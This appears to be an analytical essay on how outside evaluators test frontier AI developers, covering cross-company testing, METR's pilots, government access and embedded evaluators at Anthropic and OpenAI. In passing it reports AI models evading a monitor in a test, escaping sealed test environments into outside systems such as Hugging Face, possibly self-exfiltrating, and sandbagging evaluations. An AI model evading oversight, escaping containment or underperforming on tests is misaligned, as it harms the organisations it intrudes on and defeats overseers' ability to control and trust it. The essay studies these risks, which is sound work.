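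DeepMind's leaders therefore spent years seeking separate legal structures, including one similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a group of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google had paid for the laboratory, which had run up large losses, and had little to gain from giving up control. The founders would have had far more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it.

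A smaller dispute shows more clearly what Google's ownership of DeepMind allowed. DeepMind had built an app called Streams that helped British hospitals spot patients with kidney problems, and in 2016 it appointed a panel of outside reviewers to scrutinise its health work. The reviewers could publish their findings, and they raised concerns about DeepMind's independence from Google. In November 2018 Google announced that it would move the Streams team into its own health division, and the panel ended. The reviewers had no contract that outlasted the reorganisation. The hospitals had contracts that Google could take over only with their agreement. Most agreed, but one in Yeovil declined.

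DeepMind's leaders nevertheless gained influence after the talks failed. In 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. This gave him control of most of the company's AI research, and probably more real authority than he would have had at an independent DeepMind. That authority depended on his knowledge and on how much Google needed his researchers, so it could shrink if either changed.

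This kind of influence also doesn't bind anyone to the original promises. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, so he may have changed his mind. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but they had no formal right to hold Google or Hassabis to the terms on which DeepMind had agreed to be bought.

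## Safety testing by voluntary agreement

DeepMind's employees could at least write to their own management. An outside tester usually owns no shares in the developer and has no seat on its board or standing right to inspect its systems, so it sees only what the developer agrees to show. Developers have sometimes agreed to show a lot, even to a direct competitor.

### Two rivals test each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through public interfaces with some safety filters relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

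For much of the questioning, Anthropic used an AI auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The auditor played a user in thousands of invented situations, and another copy of Claude scored the conversations, almost always without any indication of which model it was scoring. Bowman and colleagues found no extreme failure in any model, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 concerned them. These two models often helped simulated users plan attacks or make drugs when the instructions at the start of a conversation encouraged it, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. On most of the tests, o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's best public models.

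OpenAI's results for Claude were also mixed. In its tests, both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on keeping a password secret, but testers could get past their safeguards more easily than those of o3 and o4-mini. On questions that test whether a model invents facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

Each company had built its tests around its own models, and this distorted some results. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to complete a harmful task without a monitor noticing. Claude succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to their own software, which did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI's models may have looked safer than they were because the test did not bring out their full abilities.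 OpenAI's method could favour Claude, because people had written some of its trick conversations to defeat particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the same words to Claude, which may have different weaknesses.

Anthropic published a result that put a competitor's model ahead of its own, which is modest evidence of good faith. But calculative trust could also explain this. Anyone could buy access to these models and run similar tests, so a company that exaggerated its rival's faults risked exposure. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish results on its models. Sharing the findings before publication helped both sides correct mistakes, though it could also have let them press for gentler wording.

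Both companies said they had learned from the exercise. OpenAI said the problems Anthropic found broadly matched its existing research priorities, so the tests seem to have confirmed known concerns more than they uncovered new ones. It valued the more unusual scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing. Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing because they take so much organising, and thought publishing test materials would reach more developers.

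The tests left much unexamined. Anthropic couldn't see the models' private reasoning, so it could tell that a model had behaved well but not why, and the model may have done so because it recognised the test. Anthropic left out o3-pro, a stronger version of o3, because it was hard to use with Anthropic's testing software. GPT-5 wasn't available during the tests, but OpenAI had released it by the time the two reports appeared on 27 August. Neither company could examine how the other trained its models or what it was using internally.

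### The access dispute and a contract that stalled

On 1 August 2025, between the tests and the reports, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) gives both companies' accounts. Anthropic's spokesman, Christopher Nulty, called the OpenAI staff's use of its coding tools "a direct violation of our terms of service". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's communications chief, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety".

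Both statements could be true. A company can compare a rival's model with its own for safety reasons and then use the comparison to build a better product. The disagreement is therefore partly about purpose, and access logs are better evidence of what a customer requested than of the reason for the request.

Both companies published their reports despite the dispute, and Anthropic kept access open for safety tests, but it could have refused. Earlier that year it had also cut off Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, after rumours that OpenAI might buy the company. A commercial dispute could less easily end safety testing if the testing had its own contract with separate grounds for termination.

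The two companies later tried to write such a contract. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported in September 2026 that they were still negotiating a legally binding agreement. Each company would test the other's commercial models through its API and keep none of the other's data. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage but had already abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a second-hand summary, but the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, also seems to describe talks that stopped short of a deal. A second round of testing therefore probably never took place.

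Ehsan suggests two reasons lawyers might advise against mutual testing. A rival could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. A written warning from a rival could also become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and someone got hurt. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar idea, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing is unstable because a company can avoid receiving such a warning by declining the test.

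The 2025 exercise counts against the strongest version of this argument, since both companies let a rival publish unflattering results. But the models tested were already on sale. A warning about an unreleased model would be more useful to the public and more dangerous to the developer, because the developer could still act on it. The proposed contract covered only commercial models, so it would have strengthened the 2025 arrangement without extending it to unreleased models, where testing matters most.

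Competition law is a further complication. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss slowing development. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The White House accord, which says its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, may offer some legal protection. Exchanging test results seems legally safer than agreeing on a pace of development, but the two could be hard to separate if a bad result led both companies to delay a release.

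### METR's four-company pilot

In early 2026, METR received far more access than either laboratory had given the other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how quickly the work was advancing.

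METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about the industry. The companies saw a draft a week before publication. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve the text. The report concluded that the agents could plausibly have started running on a small scale without permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

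Under this design, the companies could withhold evidence from publication but could not control METR's conclusions. If a company refused to release the fact that had most worried METR, METR could still report that it was worried, but readers couldn't check the reason. METR said it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise, though it admitted that deciding what was important took subjective judgement. Some evaluators have weaker terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the facts a laboratory most wants to protect can be the ones needed to judge its model.

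METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with companies had affected its work. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access to their models, so even a financially independent evaluator can have reason to be tactful.

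The pilot also assessed each company at a set time rather than waiting for a new product, so it covered models that the companies kept for their own staff. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluating several interacting agents instead of one model adds many more sources of variation to the result.

The most troubling term let any company withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as the company left before approving the release of its information. Four companies stayed, but if a fifth had joined and withdrawn under this rule, readers could not have known. METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

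How much a developer can hide with a silent exit depends on what outsiders know. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone knows that every developer took the test. If none of them published, people would expect each to have scored about 50, so those above 50 would do better to publish. The average of the rest would then be 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very lowest scores stay silent, and outsiders can infer from their silence that they scored badly.

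The reasoning breaks down if silence has an innocent explanation. Say that there are 200 developers, that 100 of them never took the test, and that outsiders can't tell which. The untested developers would have averaged 50. A tested developer keeps quiet if its score is below some level *t*, so about *t* of the 100 tested developers hide scores that average *t*/2. At the cut-off, a developer gains nothing by publishing, because its score equals the average of everyone who is silent:

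*t* = (100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2)/(100 + *t*).

The solution is about 41, so roughly 41 of the 100 tested developers can hide their scores. Outsiders will assume that each of them would score about 41, but their scores average only 21.

METR could have prevented a silent exit by naming the participants at the start, because a departure would then have been visible even if nobody explained it. But some companies might have refused to join on those terms, and the pilot needed participants to produce any findings. Allowing a silent exit was probably reasonable for a first attempt. It is harder to justify in later rounds, when companies know what the process involves. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

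### Government testing agreements

Government institutes also depend on voluntary agreements for access to models. In August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic under which it would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, and both sides would cooperate on research. The announcement specified no minimum testing time, no penalty for late delivery and no power to delay a release. Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which provides for sharing technical information with AISI, is not legally binding.

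The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 under such agreements in December 2024. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, the two ran separate but complementary tests before the model's release and shared their findings with OpenAI. The institutes used their own engineers and subject specialists, so OpenAI did not control the expertise behind the tests. But they had access only for "a limited period" and could not make OpenAI act on their findings.

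Access has sometimes come late or not at all. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had yet to give Britain's AISI the early access that the government believed it had secured at its AI Safety Summit five months before. TIME reported in 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it. AISI had only partial access to GPT-5.5 and couldn't properly test the final safeguards. Testers can find problems in an early version, but they need the final version to check whether the developer has fixed them.

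Developers still have good reasons to cooperate. Governments employ people with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and a favourable evaluation may reassure customers. Refusing could also strengthen the case for statutory inspection. These incentives have led to frequent testing, but they are weakest just before an important launch, when a delay would hurt the developer most and the institute cannot require one.

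Some government testing gives the developer even more control over the results. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, agreed with the American institute to develop new evaluations together. A developer can take these tests with Scale AI and choose whether to share its results with the institute. This means the government does not have to build every testing facility itself, but it also lets developers withhold poor results. The institute could reduce this problem without seeing any scores if Scale AI told it which models had taken the test.

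An institute could also publish the dates on which it requested a model, first received it, and received the final version. If a developer delivered a model two days before its release, the public would then know how little the testing could have covered. The institute could do this without having any power over the release and without revealing technical secrets. But it would have to be willing to embarrass a company whose next model it hoped to test.

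### Responsibility for containing a test

A testing agreement must also settle who will stop a model from doing harm during the test. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests. Hugging Face detected and announced the attack days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

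*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered outside organisations' real systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were involved and that the tests dated back to April, months before the disclosure. METR, which had helped document the Hugging Face attack, was investigating Anthropic's incidents by early October.

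Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed misconfigured tests involving Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models' hacking abilities. A contractor brings skills that a developer may lack, but the developer may assume that the contractor has isolated the test environment, while the contractor assumes that the developer is watching the model.

Even if the developer and the contractor both know that nobody has checked the environment, neither may have enough reason to check it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the environment has a fault, which would cause damage of 1,000. A careful check costs 10 and finds 90% of faults, so it prevents expected damage of 0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 and is worth making. But if the developer would bear only 20% of the damage and the contractor 10%, with outsiders bearing the rest, the check is worth 9 to the developer and 4.5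 to the contractor. Both amounts are less than the check costs, so each would rather not pay for it.

If their contract instead makes the developer responsible for the contractor's share as well, the developer bears 30% of the damage. The check is now worth 13.5 to the developer, so it pays for the check. Assigning responsibility clearly can therefore protect outsiders even if they still bear most of the damage. But if the two companies together bore only 20%, the check would be worth 9 to whichever of them was responsible, which is less than it costs. Outsiders would then need a law that made the companies pay more.

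The developer is usually the better party to hold responsible, because it can cut off the model and can afford a larger penalty than a small contractor. The contractor could still build the environment, but someone who didn't build it should confirm that it is sealed before the test starts. The contract should also name the person who watches the test and has authority to stop it without a manager's approval.

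A contractor with several clients could repeat one mistake at all of them. If it discovers such a mistake while working for Meta, for example, its confidentiality terms should allow it to warn Google the same day. If a model has entered another organisation's systems, that organisation needs a warning even more urgently. It has no contract with the developer or the contractor, so they have to decide in advance which of them will call it.

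## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers who receive only a finished model learn little about how its developer trained it, monitors it or uses it internally. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who remain employed by another organisation but work inside the developer with access to its systems, documents or people.

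In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down and committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would host them too. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study how models work and behave, Transluce and Goodfire.

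### How the terms differ

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station staff inside it. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic only because the company agreed to it.

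METR is also the only evaluator with such generous terms. Anthropic is building a three-tier scheme, and only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic says that new partners start with less while it finds out whether they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

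OpenAI built its programme around specific questions. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work covertly against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

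The table compares the announced terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Clubic relay Anthropic's announcement, while thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

| Right | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Material chosen for each assessment, such as source code, training data, test results and unfinished versions of models |
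| Staff and internal messages | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk; no separate limit on messages in the announced terms | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest others; none of the four has access to Slack, the company's messaging system |
| Choice of questions | METR may assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Each assessor agrees a scope with OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
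| Funding | METR takes no payment but receives free access to models | METR takes no payment; OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |
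| Redaction | Anthropic may remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Dispute resolution | METR may criticise redactions publicly; no arbitrator in the announced terms | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions; no arbitrator in the announced terms |
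| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally; the METR team works apart from METR's other projects there | OpenAI says its procedures take account of independence, but the announced terms contain no specific rule |
| Duration and termination | No end date or notice period in the announced terms | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce; no notice period in the announced terms |

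Neither company's announced terms let an evaluator delay or stop a model.

Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, as METR does. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when an assessment requires them.

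### Altman's promise

Critics quickly compared OpenAI's terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's own descriptions, in which it offers Apollo and Transluce access to researchers "who can provide context" but mentions only models and records for METR. Von Arx also asked people to imagine being an employee without access to Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

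OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi thinks it may well satisfy those commitments, but points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

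The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee can normally read colleagues' messages, question anyone and stay longer than six weeks. But OpenAI's terms are better than Anthropic's in some ways. They cover four organisations with different skills and include access to source code and unfinished models, which developers guard especially closely. An evaluator with a precise question and the right data may also learn more than one with a desk and general permission to look around.

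The narrow scope is a bigger problem, because evaluators can't investigate dangers outside what was agreed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. A further assessment of its monitoring is supposed to be broader, but the two sides haven't settled what it will cover.

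thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Murati's testimony about a model that was to bypass the Deployment Safety Board concerned a failure of that kind. Apollo could confirm all four of its claims about subversion without ever learning whether managers had skipped a required review. At Anthropic, METR may report on the company's practices as well as its models.

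### What the evaluators may publish

METR's most unusual right at Anthropic is to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. If Anthropic deleted an embarrassing paragraph and called it customer data, METR could tell readers that the label was wrong. The paragraph would stay secret, but hiding it would do some damage to Anthropic's reputation.

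METR's right to object to redactions only helps if METR is willing to criticise its host. In its earlier pilot with four companies, it set a fairly high bar for objecting. Readers also have to take METR's word, because they can't see the missing text. Still, the right is stronger than Apollo's. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and how far readers can assess them, but this isn't quite the same as saying that OpenAI had no good reason for the redaction.

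Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, before it can publish what employees tell it. If an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo would have to find logs showing this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal.

There is a good argument for some rule like this, since an engineer may be mistaken, repeat a rumour or have a grudge, and OpenAI should have a chance to correct errors. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing, and may decline to give an opinion if the managers refuse. But OpenAI is confirming or denying facts about itself, and the announced terms don't require it to confirm something just because it is true.

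Readers can learn less from a refusal if OpenAI often refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose half the statements Apollo wants to publish are damaging and half are harmless, and OpenAI declines to confirm 90% of the damaging ones. If it also declines to confirm 10% of the harmless ones, to protect trade secrets, then 45 of every 50 refusals, or 90%, are for damaging statements. If it declines to confirm 60% of the harmless ones, the share falls to 45 of every 75, or 60%. OpenAI can make its refusals less revealing by refusing to confirm more harmless statements. Apollo could limit this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI gave.

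OpenAI does not have a veto over Apollo's reports. Apollo writes its own conclusions, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes them as independent and the supporting evidence as limited. But OpenAI has what amounts to a veto over some individual facts, because it can keep an employee's statement out of a report by declining to attest to it, unless Apollo finds other proof. Transluce's terms are stricter. It may not tell the public anything it finds about internal-only models, which are the models the public has the fewest other sources of information about.

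Apollo might conclude that OpenAI's models have probably attempted subversion but be unable to publish the examples. Readers who already trusted Apollo would take that conclusion seriously, but OpenAI could tell everyone else that the report lacked evidence.

### Talking to staff, and three dismissals

OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview. If someone who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. It has a legitimate interest in knowing who is discussing its secrets with an organisation that also works with its rivals.

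But an employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the conversation. If 20 employees know about a problem and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator in private, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the prospect of the company finding out cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff the day before Anthropic announced its terms. Von Arx told NPR that interviews are also useful because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

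OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers could make its staff even more cautious. All three had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three say that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

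One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised much more, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. The timing doesn't prove that this question, or his work with METR, led to his dismissal. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for the dismissals, since no company can give outsiders deep access if its staff ignore the agreed limits.

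Whether or not the dismissals were fair, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after working with an evaluator have reason to say less to the next one, even when the rules allow them to say more. OpenAI could reassure staff by publishing a list of subjects they may always discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, which helps but gives them little protection if a manager later objects.

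### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still depends on developers for free access to their models.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic. They point out that Anthropic has close links to the AI safety movement, from which METR emerged. A shared outlook could affect METR's judgement, but it wouldn't necessarily make METR lenient. For instance, it might make both organisations too ready to see danger in how fast AI is advancing. Free access gives an evaluator a more direct reason to go easy on a developer. An evaluator from outside the movement would help with Sacks's worry, but it would need access of its own.

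The consulting company Accenture is from outside the movement but has a more obvious conflict of interest. It owns Faculty, an AI business that will attack Anthropic's models in simulations, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic says its evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture directly for this first phase. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, according to Clubic, so Accenture would have a large new business to protect.

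In Anthropic's defence, somebody has to pay for this work, and companies routinely pay the auditors of their accounts. Anthropic says that the government or a dedicated fund should eventually finance it. Accenture is also big enough to survive losing one client, unlike most specialist evaluators. But if a damaging report ended the wider partnership, Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee. Until someone else pays, Anthropic could at least agree to a fee that doesn't depend on the results and give up the power to cancel the contract after a bad report.

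Goodfire has an awkward relationship with OpenAI too. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which thezvi compares to contract work. That may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much of a check on the company.

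METR takes no fees, but Anthropic and OpenAI still chose which organisations to admit, a practice that experts criticised to Reuters. A company can pick an evaluator whose methods it expects to produce favourable results, and outsiders wouldn't know which applicants it had turned away.

### What METR has reported about Anthropic

The OpenAI assessments are too new to have shown much, and Apollo has not said when its pilot will begin. METR has a longer record at Anthropic, having reviewed several of the company's risk reports before its staff began working there. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose an acceptably low risk, and METR checks the argument against evidence, some of which is not public. METR staff have also stress-tested the systems both companies use to monitor their AI agents and found new weaknesses, although at OpenAI they could not independently disclose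 what the company had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people using it. METR (2025) describes the non-public evidence it used: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

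In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. In May, METR turned to the risk that AI would automate AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

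METR published two versions of both 2026 reviews as Anthropic revised the reports, and explained how the versions differed. This is a sensible way to handle corrections, because if METR had replaced its first verdict, readers could not have told whether Anthropic had fixed problems in the original report or persuaded METR to change its mind.

METR published its most important findings on 5 November, in a review of the August risk report's section on automated research and a much deeper study of the same subject. For the study, its staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed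 roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number.

Access to unreleased models changed METR's result. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Using the company's index of test scores, METR got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed the higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable unreleased model claimed on average to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees had answered informal polls with little effort and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

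METR also compared Anthropic's public August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No outsider could have established this from the public report alone. This finding is also the best evidence so far against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it.

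It is not conclusive, though. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors might like to hear that its technology was improving twice as fast as before. A report that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules, or that one of its best-selling models was unsafe, would be a harder test of the company's tolerance.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing the causes of the acceleration would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

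His argument about danger has some force, and it would apply even to a developer with no commercial interest. But accepting it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks ideal, on a question where researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic could show the unredacted study to a second group of experts, who would have to keep its contents secret but could say publicly whether they agreed with METR. That would give readers a check on METR's interpretation without revealing the method to other developers.

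The heavy redactions don't show that the October terms have failed, because this study had different terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, while the October terms, which cover the embedded team, limit redactions to narrow categories. McCandlish says the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The first real test of the October terms will come when METR's embedded team wants to publish something that Anthropic wants to withhold and that falls outside those categories.

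Anthropic also doesn't have to act on METR's findings. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said only that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. So an outsider can now say publicly that the company has passed a limit, but the company still decides whether it agrees and what to do.

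Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has a formal right to request an outside review of the August risk report. It had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, by agreement with the company. The trust's right would matter much more if Anthropic ever stopped inviting reviewers, and it would help if the trustees had used it before then.

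### What a court could enforce

METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding confidentiality agreements. If the contracts match the announcements, the evaluators' duty of secrecy is probably the easiest term to enforce, because a leak usually leaves some trace and a developer can estimate the financial loss from a leaked trade secret. The developer's duty to show the evaluator everything relevant is much harder to enforce, because an evaluator who never hears of a document can't complain that it is missing.

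METR's right to publish is also fairly secure, because METR can use it without going to court. Anthropic would then have to persuade a judge that METR had broken the agreement. The redaction categories also help, because a judge or an expert could read a disputed passage in private and decide whether it contained customer data or legal advice.

OpenAI's promise not to remove a finding only because it is unfavourable would be difficult to test in the same way. Almost any embarrassing fact from inside a company is also confidential, so OpenAI would nearly always have a permitted reason for removing it, and Apollo would have to prove the company's real motive. The limits on what OpenAI may withhold from Apollo raise the same problem, since security and intellectual property could cover a lot of material. A neutral expert with access to both versions of a report could judge whether the stated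 reason was plausible, even without knowing the motive.

Time is another obstacle. If OpenAI delivered Transluce's data three weeks late, half of the six-week assessment would be gone, and the rest would probably pass before a court heard the case. Damages would also do little for an unpaid evaluator, because courts usually base them on what the claimant has lost. METR would lose little income if Anthropic shut it out, although the public might lose a great deal. The contracts would work better if they extended each assessment by a day for every day of delay and let the evaluator publish the reason for the delay.

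Altman's September pledge, Anthropic's encouragement to its staff and OpenAI's hope of deeper access later depend almost entirely on reputation, as do the follow-up assessments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to work together for about eight more weeks in early 2027, with access to information on how test results affect release decisions. That prospect gives both sides a reason to behave well now, but it also gives Transluce a reason to be gentle in its first report.

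Reputation will protect the evaluators only while they can tell people what has happened to them. METR can do this while it is at Anthropic, but the announced terms don't settle what happens if the company asks it to leave. It would help if METR also had the right, once its access ended, to publish what it had found and why it left.

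## When one party cannot verify what the other's AI can do

Even if METR had every right it could want at Anthropic, including a guarantee that it could publish after the company asked it to leave, it could still tell the public in good faith that a model was safe and be wrong. Rights and trust affect what people do with information that one of them already has, but sometimes nobody knows what a model can do.

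A dangerous ability can stay hidden for three reasons. The developer may know about it and not disclose it. The developer may not have found it, perhaps because its testers had too little time or gave the model the wrong tools. Or the model may perform worse, or behave better, in a test than it would in use. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports evidence that a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sandbagging in September 2025.

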